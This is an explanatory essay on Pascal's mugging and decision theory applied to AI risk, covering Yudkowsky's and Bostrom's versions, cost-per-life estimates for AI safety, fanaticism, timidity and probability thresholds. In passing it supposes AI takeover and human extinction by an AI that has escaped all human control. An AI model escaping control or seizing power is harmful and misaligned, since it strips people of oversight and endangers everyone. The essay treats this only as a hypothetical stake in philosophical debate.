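# Pascal's Mugging and Computing Risk: Weighing Vast, Improbable Harms Against Observed Ones

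## What Pascal's mugging is and how it came to be applied to computing

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. An unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for money and promises, or threatens, something enormous. The passer-by doesn't believe the stranger but can't entirely rule the claim out. If the stakes are big enough, paying is the better choice by the usual method for weighing uncertain options. Hardly anyone thinks paying is sensible, but there is much less agreement on which step of the reasoning to reject. Critics have since also used the name as an accusation against people who devote money or careers to preventing catastrophes from future artificial intelligence (AI).

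The usual method is to pick the option with the highest expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. To borrow an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, suppose a game costs a dollar to play. A fair coin pays three dollars on heads and nothing on tails. The player ends up two dollars ahead half the time and one dollar behind the other half, so the expected value is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2), or fifty cents. Not playing is worth zero, so it makes sense to play. (Philosophers often write "expected utility", where utility is a number for how much the person values an outcome. The sum is the same.)

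Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, applied this kind of sum to religion. He thought that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but that everyone has to live one way or the other. If God exists, the believer gains an eternity of happiness, which Pascal treated as infinite. Infinity times any positive probability is still infinity, so believing is the better bet whether the chance of God's existence is one in two or one in a trillion. Critics of this argument, known as Pascal's wager, have often objected to its use of infinity. Some doubt that infinite value means anything, and others point out that a rival god could offer an infinite reward for the opposite behaviour. Pascal's mugging matters because it raises the same problem without infinity.

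### Yudkowsky's version

The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity that works on the risks of advanced AI. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a computer program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

The arrows in that number are a notation devised by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One arrow is an ordinary power, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows stack the powers, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the 27th, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows give a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 layers tall, a number with far more digits than there are atoms in the known universe. The mugger's number, 3↑↑↑↑3, has four arrows but takes only six characters to write.

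The problem arises because 3↑↑↑↑3 has such a short description. Yudkowsky was thinking about Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor in which the prior probability of a hypothesis (its probability before any evidence comes in) depends on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A description K bits long gets a prior of roughly 2 to the power of minus K, so every extra bit halves it. The mugger's story has a tiny prior because it takes many bits to describe a world outside this one, a gigantic computer in that world, and a man in an alley with access to it. But the size of the threat adds almost nothing to the length, because a very short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3. If the mugger raises his threat from 27 victims to 3↑↑↑↑3, he adds a handful of bits, which divides the prior by a modest factor, but he multiplies the stakes by a factor too large for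 anyone to write out. Yudkowsky gave the example of a probability written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that probability still gives roughly 3↑↑↑↑3.

A reader raised a natural objection under the post: the stranger might just as well kill all those people *because* he got his five dollars. If he were exactly as likely to kill them when paid as when refused, the two chances would cancel. But with stakes this large, even the slightest difference between them outweighs everything else in the sum. Another reader immediately suggested a reason for such a difference, which is that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance would predict.

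Yudkowsky posed this as a problem for AI design. A person would laugh at the mugger and walk on, but a program built to calculate probabilities and values in this way would act on the result, even if that meant sacrificing the real Earth. He had no solution. He considered a penalty on hypotheses that require enormous computations, but called it a hack, since it would also favour the idea that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop. He wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay, but admitted that he could not state the principle behind his refusal and left the question to any philosophers reading.

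### Bostrom's arithmetic

In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a three-page dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun, and credited Yudkowsky for the name in a footnote. The numbers in the dialogue are small enough to work through by hand.

The mugger first offers money. He promises that if Pascal hands over his wallet, he will bring back twice its contents tomorrow, or ten times. Pascal refuses and, when pressed, puts the chance that the mugger is honest at perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents. The wallet holds 10 livres, and Pascal reasonably replies that there might be one chance in a thousand of getting 100 livres, but the chance of getting 20,000 is much lower because the mugger probably doesn't have that much. Pascal's confidence falls as the promised sum grows, so the deal never becomes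 attractive.

So the mugger offers happy life instead of livres. He claims to come from the "Seventh Dimension" and to have magic powers that can deliver any finite quantity of happy life. Pascal gives that one chance in a quadrillion (10¹⁵). The mugger then asks how likely it is that he has the powers *and* will use them to keep any promise he might make, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Because he has fixed this probability before hearing how much the mugger will promise, he can no longer lower it as the promise grows, which was the defence that worked when the mugger offered livres.

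The rest is multiplication. Let the wallet be worth one happy day, or 1 unit of value. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days, at one chance in 10 quadrillion, has an expected value of exactly 1. Take away the wallet and the net gain is zero, a fair bet. The mugger then offers a hundred times as much, 1,000 quadrillion happy days:

(10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶) − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99

Pascal expects to come out 99 units ahead ("nearly 100", in the mugger's words), so he hands over the wallet. Just before doing so, he wonders aloud whether he is confused about infinities, and the mugger correctly assures him that nothing in the offer is infinite.

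Pascal agreed along the way that his scale of value has no upper limit, that 2,000 happy days are worth exactly twice as much as 1,000, that he has no aversion to risk, and that he does not discount the future. Someone who rejects one of these premises may be able to justify keeping the wallet, but anyone who accepts them all, along with the probability of one in 10 quadrillion, must conclude that handing it over has the higher expected value. A Pascal's mugging is a case in which a tiny probability of a vast but finite outcome gives an apparently absurd choice the highest expected value.

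### From the alley to AI risk

Pascal's mugging came to be applied to computing because of how large humanity's future could be. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what that future could hold. Bostrom has also estimated that it could hold around 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each, if people learn to travel between solar systems and to emulate human brains in computers. Multiplying a number that large by almost any reduction in the risk of extinction gives an expected benefit far greater than that of any other good cause.

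In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews reported on Vox from a conference of effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. He kept hearing this calculation there. People told him that even a very small chance of reducing AI risk was worth more than anything one could do about global poverty. He replied with a version of Pascal's mugging, in an extract reprinted in *my expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021). A wizard says that humanity will go extinct unless he gets ten dollars for a spell, and Matthews argued that by the conference-goers' logic one ought to pay him.

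Matthews made a further point, which Scott Alexander quoted at length and disputed in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). If a $1,000 donation to MIRI cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 10⁻¹⁷, and 10⁵² lives are at stake, the donation saves 10³⁵ lives in expectation. If the cut is smaller by nearly fifty orders of magnitude, the same donation saves about a ten-trillionth of one life. Matthews did not believe anyone could tell which figure was closer to the truth, and said that the probabilities in such arguments were "literally just made up".

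The charge annoyed its targets, partly because of where the idea had come from. Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, pointed out that Yudkowsky had presented the mugging as an unsolved puzzle, and that MIRI had disowned it as a reason for action years before. This seems right, but a commenter under Carey's piece who had been at the same conference had heard people argue just as Matthews described, so some people did hold the position he was attacking. Matthews has since changed his mind about some of it. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (April 2026), he wrote of "whiffing it in 2015" and said he now takes the AI forecasters' wilder predictions much more seriously. This concession about their forecasts doesn't affect the wizard's logic.

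### Two complaints in one word

Critics who call an argument "Pascalian" can mean that the probability it relies on is tiny, or that no evidence supports that probability. Matthews meant both. Most people who use the word don't say which they mean, and this seems to cause much of the disagreement over AI.

In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2009) described a pattern he kept meeting in conversations about cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. One person mentions a large payoff, perhaps a thousand more years of life. The other asks, "Isn't that a form of Pascal's Wager?", and assumes that the chance must be minute and that nothing supports the idea apart from its payoff. Neither assumption follows, because you can't infer from the size of a payoff how likely it is or how well anyone knows that likelihood.

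In practice, a risk can also be open to one complaint and not the other. The chance that a giant asteroid strikes the Earth in a given year is very small, but astronomers can estimate it fairly well. AI is nearly the reverse case. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, reports that people who work in AI safety gave answers such as 10%, 20% and 50% when asked how likely human extinction is within the next decade. Those numbers are not tiny, but they are judgements by people who found the danger convincing enough to work on it. So an advocate who replies "but it's 10%!" has answered the complaint about size but not the one about evidence.

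Probabilities called "tiny" can differ by many orders of magnitude. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, observes that people routinely insure against risks of about one in a million, or act to prevent them, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. A one-in-a-million chance is ten billion times greater than the probability that Pascal, in Bostrom's story, assigns to the mugger keeping his promise.

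### Which probability, and what kind of harm

Even when people agree on the size of a probability, it can be unclear what it measures. Baseline risk is the probability of a catastrophe without a given action. The difference made is how much the action changes that probability. Suppose (the figures are only for illustration) that a factory robot has a 2% chance of injuring someone this year, and that a safety fence would lower this to 0.5%. The baseline risk is 2%, and the fence makes a difference of 1.5 percentage points. Now suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and that one researcher's whole career would lower it to 9.9999%. The baseline risk is five times the robot's, but the difference made is one in a million. Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that whether somebody faces a mugging depends on the difference made rather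 than the baseline risk.

Harms also differ in how we know about them. An observed harm has happened, and people can count it and trace it to a particular system. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses of radiation, some of them fatal, and investigators traced accidents to specific faults in its software. The Therac-25 was a specialised system, a computer or robot built for one kind of task, such as driving, welding or scoring benefit claims. A speculative harm is of a kind that has not yet happened, so estimates of its probability rest on argument or judgement rather than counted cases. The standard example is the extinction of humanity by an AI that has escaped all human control. "Speculative" describes the evidence, so a speculative harm may still be likely, and every kind of observed harm was speculative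 until it first happened.

### Four positions

People who have thought about the mugging and about AI tend to end up in one of four places.

Some accept fanaticism, the view that a large enough outcome can make up for any probability, however small. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that the alternatives are worse. Others would change the decision rule, for example by adopting a probability threshold and ignoring any outcome that falls below it, however large. A third group, which includes many people who work on AI safety, denies that AI risk has a tiny probability and does not defend the mugger. The fourth position is to deal with observed harms first, by finding those that specialised systems have already caused, investigating and repairing them one at a time, and revising the rules after each.

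These positions can overlap. Someone can think it quite likely that AI will cause human extinction and still believe that the best way to prepare is to fix the machines that are hurting people now.

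## The case for letting the stakes decide

People who let the stakes decide think the mugger's arithmetic is basically sound. They mostly apply it to human survival, so they begin by counting the people who might live in the future.

### Counting the lives at stake

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom made several such counts, including the 10⁵² lives mentioned earlier, which he gave as 10⁵⁴ years of life. He then supposed that this figure had only a 1% chance of being right, and calculated that lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives".

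The multiplication is easy to redo. A 1% chance of 10⁵² lives is 10⁵⁰ lives in expectation. A billionth is 10⁻⁹ and a percentage point is 10⁻², so the cut in risk is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰. That gives:

10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

But a hundred billion times a billion is only 10²⁰, so Bostrom's published conclusion is too small for his inputs by a factor of ten billion, or a trillion if we count years of life instead of lives. The error understates his case, so it doesn't hurt it. Still, it's odd that an error this large leaves the argument's advice unchanged. A supporter could call that robust, while someone with Matthews's doubts would say that the numbers never measured anything.

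Bostrom also gave a much more modest version, without space travel or emulated minds. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, there will be 10¹⁶ hundred-year lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) then saves a hundred million (10⁸) lives in expectation. This time the published figure matches the inputs. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, describe 10¹⁶ as a typical lower-end estimate of the number of future lives.

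Even the modest version may be too generous, because people who survive one catastrophe can still die in the next. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argues that estimates like Bostrom's are inflated, beginning with cumulative risk, the chance of catastrophe added up over the whole future. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity faces a 10% chance of extinction every century. If it survives this century, it can expect about nine more. At a billion lives per century, that makes nine billion future lives instead of 10¹⁶, so Bostrom's cut in risk would save 90 lives instead of a hundred million.

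The usual reply is that an expected number is an average, and a few very large possibilities can dominate an average. If there is a 1% chance that the danger fades and people last the billion years, that possibility alone adds 10¹⁴ lives to the expected number. To bring the expected number down to billions, one has to be almost certain that the long future will never happen.

### What a hundred dollars buys

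This arithmetic matters only if somebody can change the risk. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) tried to estimate what that would cost. Strong longtermism is their name for the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. Their benchmark is distributing bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

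Their estimate for AI safety assumes at least a 0.1% chance, over the coming century, of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction, including an AI takeover or a dictator using AI to make his rule permanent. They also assume that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent the catastrophe in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The spending would therefore cut the absolute risk by 0.001%, or one in 100,000, which averages out to 10⁻¹² for each $100. They use three values for the expected number of future lives: a main estimate of 10²⁴, a low one of 10¹⁸, and a "restricted" one of 10¹⁴ for a humanity that never leaves Earth and never creates digital minds.

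They make similar estimates for pandemics and asteroids. For pandemics, they start from a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction this century and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce that risk by a relative 1%. For asteroids, they estimate the cost of searching for the remaining objects more than ten kilometres across. The chance that one of these will hit the Earth in the next hundred years is about 1 in 150 million.

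| Lives saved per $100, in expectation | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

AI safety is the only one of the three that beats bednets in every column, but it also has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers have catalogued asteroids for decades, whereas Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide an estimate for AI safety. Their 0.1% is well below the survey answers they cite, but the 1% they suppose a billion dollars would achieve is only their own estimate.

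Greaves and MacAskill consider how wrong their estimates would have to be to change the ranking. In the right-hand column, AI safety is 4,000 times better than bednets, so the inputs can shrink a good deal before that happens. Bednets do more good if there are only 10¹⁴ future lives, the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 0.001%, and a billion dollars removes only 0.001% of that chance, because $100 spent on AI safety then saves 0.001 of a life. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be unreasonable to believe all three things at once, though they admit this is contentious. They add that if nothing useful can be done today, society could still pay for research into what would help, or save the money until an opportunity appears. A critic who rejects the argument on these grounds has to think that all of those options are close to worthless.

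The argument so far hasn't required anyone to accept a really tiny probability. One in 100,000 is ten times the risk of dying while cycling 35 miles, a risk people wear helmets to reduce. But it takes a billion dollars of a society's money to buy that one in 100,000. A person who gives $10,000 buys a hundred-thousandth of it, or one in ten billion. (The paper's example has a budget of $10 billion, which would make it one in a hundred billion.) Greaves and MacAskill concede that this may be small enough to worry about, and call fanaticism one of the most plausible places for their argument to fail. They tentatively conclude that it doesn't fail there, because the theories that avoid fanaticism also have serious problems.

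### In defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson goes further and says that we should accept fanaticism. His example is Dyson's Wager, in which a donor can give $2,000 to one of two charities. The first is certain to use it to prevent a death from malaria. The second does speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future. If the universe happens to have the right structure, and if this donation makes the difference, the research will one day allow infinitely many blissful lives. The chance of this could be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, but Wilkinson still thinks the second charity is the better choice.

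Fanaticism in this sense requires only a large enough finite prize, not an infinite one. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) also defines a version for disasters, which is the one that matters for extinction. It holds that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse.

Most people find this absurd, and Wilkinson tries to explain why their reaction deserves little weight. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. People clearly judge small probabilities poorly, but I don't think this is a strong reason to discount their reaction here.

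Ignoring a 1% chance is a mistake because such things happen all the time, but it doesn't follow that ignoring a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance is also a mistake. His better arguments, and those of Beckstead and Thomas, concern what else a person who rejects fanaticism has to believe.

### The devil's trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) tell a story about a dying man who receives a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 0.999 probability of working. The deal seems excellent, so the man accepts, and the devil offers another like it. After 50,000 trades, the man holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night.

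The same thing happens, rather faster, if each trade cuts the probability by 1% of its current value and multiplies the prize by ten:

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.9801 |
| 69 | 10⁶⁹ | about 1 in 2 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 4,600 | 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ | about 1 in 10²⁰ |

After n trades the probability is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 10⁻²⁰ at trade 4,583. Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 10 × 0.99, or 9.9, so someone who maximises expected years accepts every trade. The paradox arises as long as each ticket looks better than the one before, whether or not expected value is the reason.

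Suppose each ticket really is better than the one before it. Ticket 1 is better than ticket 0, and ticket 2 is better than ticket 1. If "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C), ticket 2 is better than ticket 0. Repeating this step, we conclude that ticket 4,600 is better than a year of life for certain. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to deny either that every trade was an improvement or that "better than" is transitive. Beckstead and Thomas call the person who accepts the last ticket reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical, and the person who refuses a trade timid.

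Timidity is less sensible than it sounds, because a timid person must refuse some trade however much the devil improves the prize. In that trade, no finite prize, even a trillion times as many years, can make up for a 1% cut in the probability. Such a trade must exist whether the timid person thinks that there is a limit to how good a life can get or that probabilities below some threshold don't count.

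Beckstead and Thomas make the refusal harder to defend. In their example, a machine has a 10% chance of being switched on by a raffle, and saves 1,000 people if it is. An engineer offers to redesign it so that it saves 10,000, but with a 1% failure rate, and only 999 saved if it fails. Almost everyone would approve the change. The next redesign saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. After a thousand redesigns, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people when it works and nobody when it fails, and it has a 9.9% chance of working instead of 10%. A timid person who thinks the original machine was at least as good as the final one must object to some redesign that multiplied the number saved by ten and, at worst, cost one life.

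### Distant galaxies and ancient Egypt

Timidity also makes choices depend on facts that nobody can affect. In the simplest case, a timid person thinks that the total value of the world has an upper limit. If wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the world may already be near that limit. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then add almost no value, but those distant events seem a poor reason to leave people in poverty.

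Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid view has a version of this problem. By definition, a timid person will sometimes refuse a slightly lower probability in return for a much larger prize. Suppose that one of the refused prizes includes some lives that might exist in another galaxy, whatever anyone here decides. Without those lives, the choice is between two plans for our own galaxy. The timid person still has to say that one plan isn't better than the other, even though it could create a trillion times as many lives and is a trillion times more likely to succeed.

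One might reply that we should judge an act only by the difference it makes, which would leave distant lives out of the calculation. Beckstead and Thomas mention this idea and cite work by Greaves and others that raises objections to it.

Wilkinson reaches a similar result using an example about ancient Egypt. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that Anna can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving an enormous number. Anna rejects fanaticism and prefers saving the one life for certain, however large that number is. She also cares about the total value of everything that ever happens, and she doesn't know how good life was in ancient Egypt. Her estimate of its value could be off by the equivalent of billions of lives in either direction.

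Suppose we set a target for the total value of the world. Saving one life takes the total past the target only if everything else leaves it less than one life short, and Anna is so uncertain about Egypt that the chance of this is under one in a billion. The gamble has a one-in-a-million chance of making up any shortfall, however large, so it is more likely to reach the target. The same is true of every target if the prize is big enough and Anna's uncertainty has long enough tails, meaning that extreme values aren't too improbable. It's very hard to deny that an option which is more likely to reach every target is better, a principle philosophers call stochastic dominance. Anna must therefore prefer the gamble after all, purely because she is unsure about ancient Egypt.

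Wilkinson extends the argument with what he calls the Indology objection, after the study of Indian history. Suppose that Anna's uncertainty concerns the Indus Valley civilisation, which archaeologists know less about, and that years of digging would settle how good life there was. Whatever she found, she would no longer be uncertain and would again prefer the certain life. She knows this in advance, but until she has done the digging, she has to say that the gamble is better. She can avoid this only by letting her ranking depend on what actually happened in the ancient world, which is arguably worse. Wilkinson finds these implications more absurd than fanaticism.

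The case is more realistic than it looks. Wilkinson cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney's argument that we really are this uncertain about the number of inhabited planets, and that this uncertainty is enough to favour many one-in-a-billion gambles. Tarsney also argues, in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), that the intuitions against fanaticism cannot be defended in their fully general form.

### What the fanatic has to accept

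However, Beckstead and Thomas also give reasons to think that recklessness is about as bad. One comes from the St Petersburg gamble, an old puzzle in which a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite.

Two separate gambles of this kind, A and B, are exactly alike, so A can't be better than B. But the player knows in advance that whatever B pays will be finite, and that once the player learns what B pays, they will wish to swap it for a ticket to A. Beckstead and Thomas show that any fanatic faces a puzzle like this, even one who rejects expected value, because fanaticism guarantees prizes large enough to build such a gamble. This looks very much like Anna's trouble with the Indus Valley. In both cases someone knows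 how they will rank the options once they learn more, whatever they learn, and can't rank them that way now. If that is a good reason to reject Anna's view, it must count against fanaticism too.

The other problem with fanaticism is that it leads back to Pascal's original wager. If some finite prize makes a tiny chance worth taking, an infinite prize does too, so the fanatic prefers any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good. Wilkinson accepts this, as Dyson's Wager shows. But many people who worry about extinction would be dismayed to learn that they should pursue a chance of heaven instead of trying to prevent extinction.

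### The man who wanted a pint

The most awkward objection to letting the stakes decide uses the same research that its supporters rely on. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour describes a man with no magic powers who asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a beer in a pub. The man hands over some academic papers on existential risk, and Pascal agrees that ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) people could live on Earth in the future. The man then says that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will kill everyone. The only company that can finish a vaccine in time also brews the beer Pascal is drinking, and it is £2 short on its electricity bill.

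Pascal thinks there is one chance in a billion that the plague is real. If it is, he gives one chance in a million that his £2 will make the difference. Together that's one in a quadrillion:

10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10 lives

Pascal objects that humanity will probably die out later anyway, and puts the chance of that at 99%. This divides the value by a hundred, but a pint that saves a tenth of a life is still a bargain, so Pascal buys the beer. The mugger says that a tenth of a life is worth 200 days, but on his own figure of 20,000 days to a life, it should be 2,000.

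A defender can't easily dispute the figure of 10¹⁶ lives, since it comes from the case for strong longtermism. The probabilities are easier to dispute, because Pascal made them up. At $4,000 a life, £2 spent on bednets saves a little under a thousandth of a life, so the pint would be a worse buy than bednets if his combined probability were below about 1 in 10¹⁹. Perhaps it should be that low, but it's hard to see how anyone could tell 1 in 10¹⁵ from 1 in 10¹⁹.

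A neater answer is to ask what else £2 could do. If Greaves and MacAskill's figures are right, each dollar spent on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 10⁻¹⁴, so £2 lowers it by more than twenty times as much as Pascal expects from the pint. A true maximiser should therefore refuse to buy the pint and donate the money. The mugger can't change this by describing a bigger human future, because AI safety would protect that future too. He would need a more believable story, or he would have to return to his story about the Seventh Dimension. This answer only helps people who trust the AI safety estimate.

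But Balfour's mugger ends by telling Pascal that from now on every choice will be like the pint. If Pascal drives to one shop, he might crash into a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that he can invent a story about the other shop too, in which its bright orange packaging puts some future politician in a bad temper. The mugger points out that the two stories are unlikely to be equally probable, and with so many lives at stake, even the smallest difference decides which shop to choose. He adds that Pascal might even have to commit murder if the calculation favoured it.

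The murder is easier to deal with. Knowing which outcome is best doesn't settle what a person may do to bring it about, and Greaves and MacAskill allow that some acts, such as torture, may be wrong whatever the stakes. They also say that the unpredictable effects of everyday choices plausibly cancel out, whereas money for AI safety has an intended effect and is more likely to help than to backfire. The argument about cancelling is convincing when someone has no reason to think one shop more dangerous than the other, because expected value depends on the probabilities a person assigns, and these are then equal. But if there are reasons on both sides, they are very unlikely to balance exactly. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a difference in probability of 1 in 10¹⁷ is worth a tenth of a life, which most people would consider more important than the convenience of the nearer shop.

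## The case for changing the rule of decision

Anyone who thinks Pascal should keep his wallet has to say which part of the reasoning is wrong. Perhaps an enormous outcome is worth less than it seems, a tiny probability should be left out of the calculation, or people shouldn't choose by expected value at all. Another option is to keep the rule and argue that Pascal got the probability wrong. All of these answers have drawbacks. That is to be expected of the ones that change the rule, because Beckstead and Thomas showed that any ranking that isn't reckless must be timid or intransitive.

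### A ceiling on value

Suppose that added lives count for less and less, and that their total value can never pass a ceiling. Philosophers call value of this kind bounded. To see how it stops the mugger, put the ceiling (purely for illustration) at the value of ten billion lives, and let the value of n lives be:

n × 10¹⁰ ÷ (n + 10¹⁰)

| Lives saved | Value, in lives |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999.9999 |
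| 10 billion | 5 billion |
| 1 trillion | 9.9 billion |
| 10¹⁶ | 9.99999 billion |
| 10⁵² | just under 10 billion |

With value capped at 10¹⁰ lives, ordinary choices come out almost as before. However much happy life the mugger promises, Pascal gives him only one chance in 10 quadrillion of delivering it, so the promise can't be worth more than 10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁶ lives, or a millionth of a life. That is about fifty minutes out of a hundred years, which is less than the day of life the wallet was worth. The cap does have to be low, though. If it were 10²⁰ lives, a big enough promise would be worth nearly 10,000 lives and Pascal would pay.

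Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that decision theorists usually derive the rule of maximising expected utility from a few axioms about preference, and that the standard axioms require utility to be bounded. Bounded value is much harder to accept in ethics, where it seems odd that a happy life should matter less because many other people are happy too.

One of Kosonen's examples is a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, option A creates a vast number of happy lives and option B creates far more. If it lands tails, A gives one person a headache and B gives two people headaches. B is surely better, but the formula above ranks A higher. Under that formula, once there are 10³⁰ happy lives, all the lives that anyone could ever add are together worth about a third of a second of one person's life, so the extra headache outweighs them.

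Under a ceiling, a smaller chance of a smaller benefit can even rank above a larger chance of a larger one. Suppose there is a 99% chance that 10¹⁶ good lives have already been lived, and a 1% chance that hardly any have. One plan adds a million lives in the first case, and the other adds ten lives in the second. The second plan is about 100,000 times better under the formula, because a million lives on top of 10¹⁶ add almost no value.

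Kosonen also proves that anyone who adds up everyone's well-being and then applies a ceiling will sometimes choose an option that is better for nobody and worse for some. Suppose ten billion people can each have a life worth one unit for certain, or a single coin toss can give all of them lives worth either 2.1 units or nothing. The toss is better for each person, with an expected value of 1.05 units. But the formula assigns 5 billion to the safe option and about 3.4 billion to the toss, so anyone following it would choose the safe option.

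### Leaving out the improbable

Nicolaus Bernoulli, the Swiss mathematician who devised the St Petersburg gamble, thought people should leave very unlikely cases out of the sum. In a passage Kosonen quotes, he wrote that such cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls". With a probability threshold of 1 in 10,000, only the first thirteen prizes in his gamble count, so its expected value is about 13 units instead of infinite.

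The French naturalist Buffon chose that threshold because it was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within the day, a danger that reasonable people ignore. The Marquis de Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within the day, because he thought nobody worried about that difference. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in his 2019 paper *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He ignores anything less likely than about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands tails fifty times in a row, but thinks people may set their own thresholds within reason. Another philosopher, Nicholas Smith, holds that ignoring small probabilities is rational but not required.

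A threshold defeats Bostrom's mugger, whose one chance in 10 quadrillion falls below all three figures, but it fails in Balfour's pub case. There, Pascal put the chance that his £2 would save humanity at one in a quadrillion, which is just above Monton's threshold, so even someone who follows Monton would have to buy the pint. The weakness is general, because a threshold changes nothing for probabilities above it. A big enough prize at 1 in 2 quadrillion still beats any certain, finite good. It seems strange to accept that gamble but consider it absurd at slightly longer odds. Kosonen allows that a vague threshold might make this easier to accept.

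People who ignore probabilities below a threshold also stop caring about differences that matter. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that below the threshold they will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one at the same odds. They won't bet on a possibility they have ruled out, however generous the terms, and a free ticket in a lottery with a sufficiently small chance of winning is worth nothing to them. One can try to fix this by letting ignored possibilities break ties, but Kosonen shows that this fails in more complicated cases.

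### The division problem

A 1-in-1,000 risk of disaster may be made up of a million separate scenarios, each with a probability of one in a billion. Someone who applies Buffon's threshold to each scenario separately will ignore them all, even though the total risk is ten times the threshold. The same can happen with Monton's lower threshold, but only if the risk is split into more than two trillion scenarios.

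It is easy to divide an event into possibilities so narrow that each is vanishingly unlikely. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023), Pascal fears that the mugger will knock him out in the next few seconds. The mugger tells him not to worry, because it might happen in ten seconds plus one quadrillionth of a second, or ten seconds plus two quadrillionths, and each of those possibilities is vanishingly unlikely.

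An obvious repair is to merge equally bad scenarios before applying the threshold. This works for the blow to Pascal's head, which hurts the same whenever it lands, but not for disasters that kill different numbers of people, because those aren't equally bad. Kosonen gives the extreme case of a dart thrown at a board on which every point carries a different prize. The dart has to land somewhere, but the chance of hitting any particular point may be zero.

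A better repair, called tail discounting, ranks all the possible outcomes from worst to best and trims both ends. An outcome counts only if there is a reasonable chance of getting something at least that bad, and also of getting something at least that good. With Buffon's threshold, this drops only the worst 100,000 of the million disasters, so the risk shrinks but doesn't disappear.

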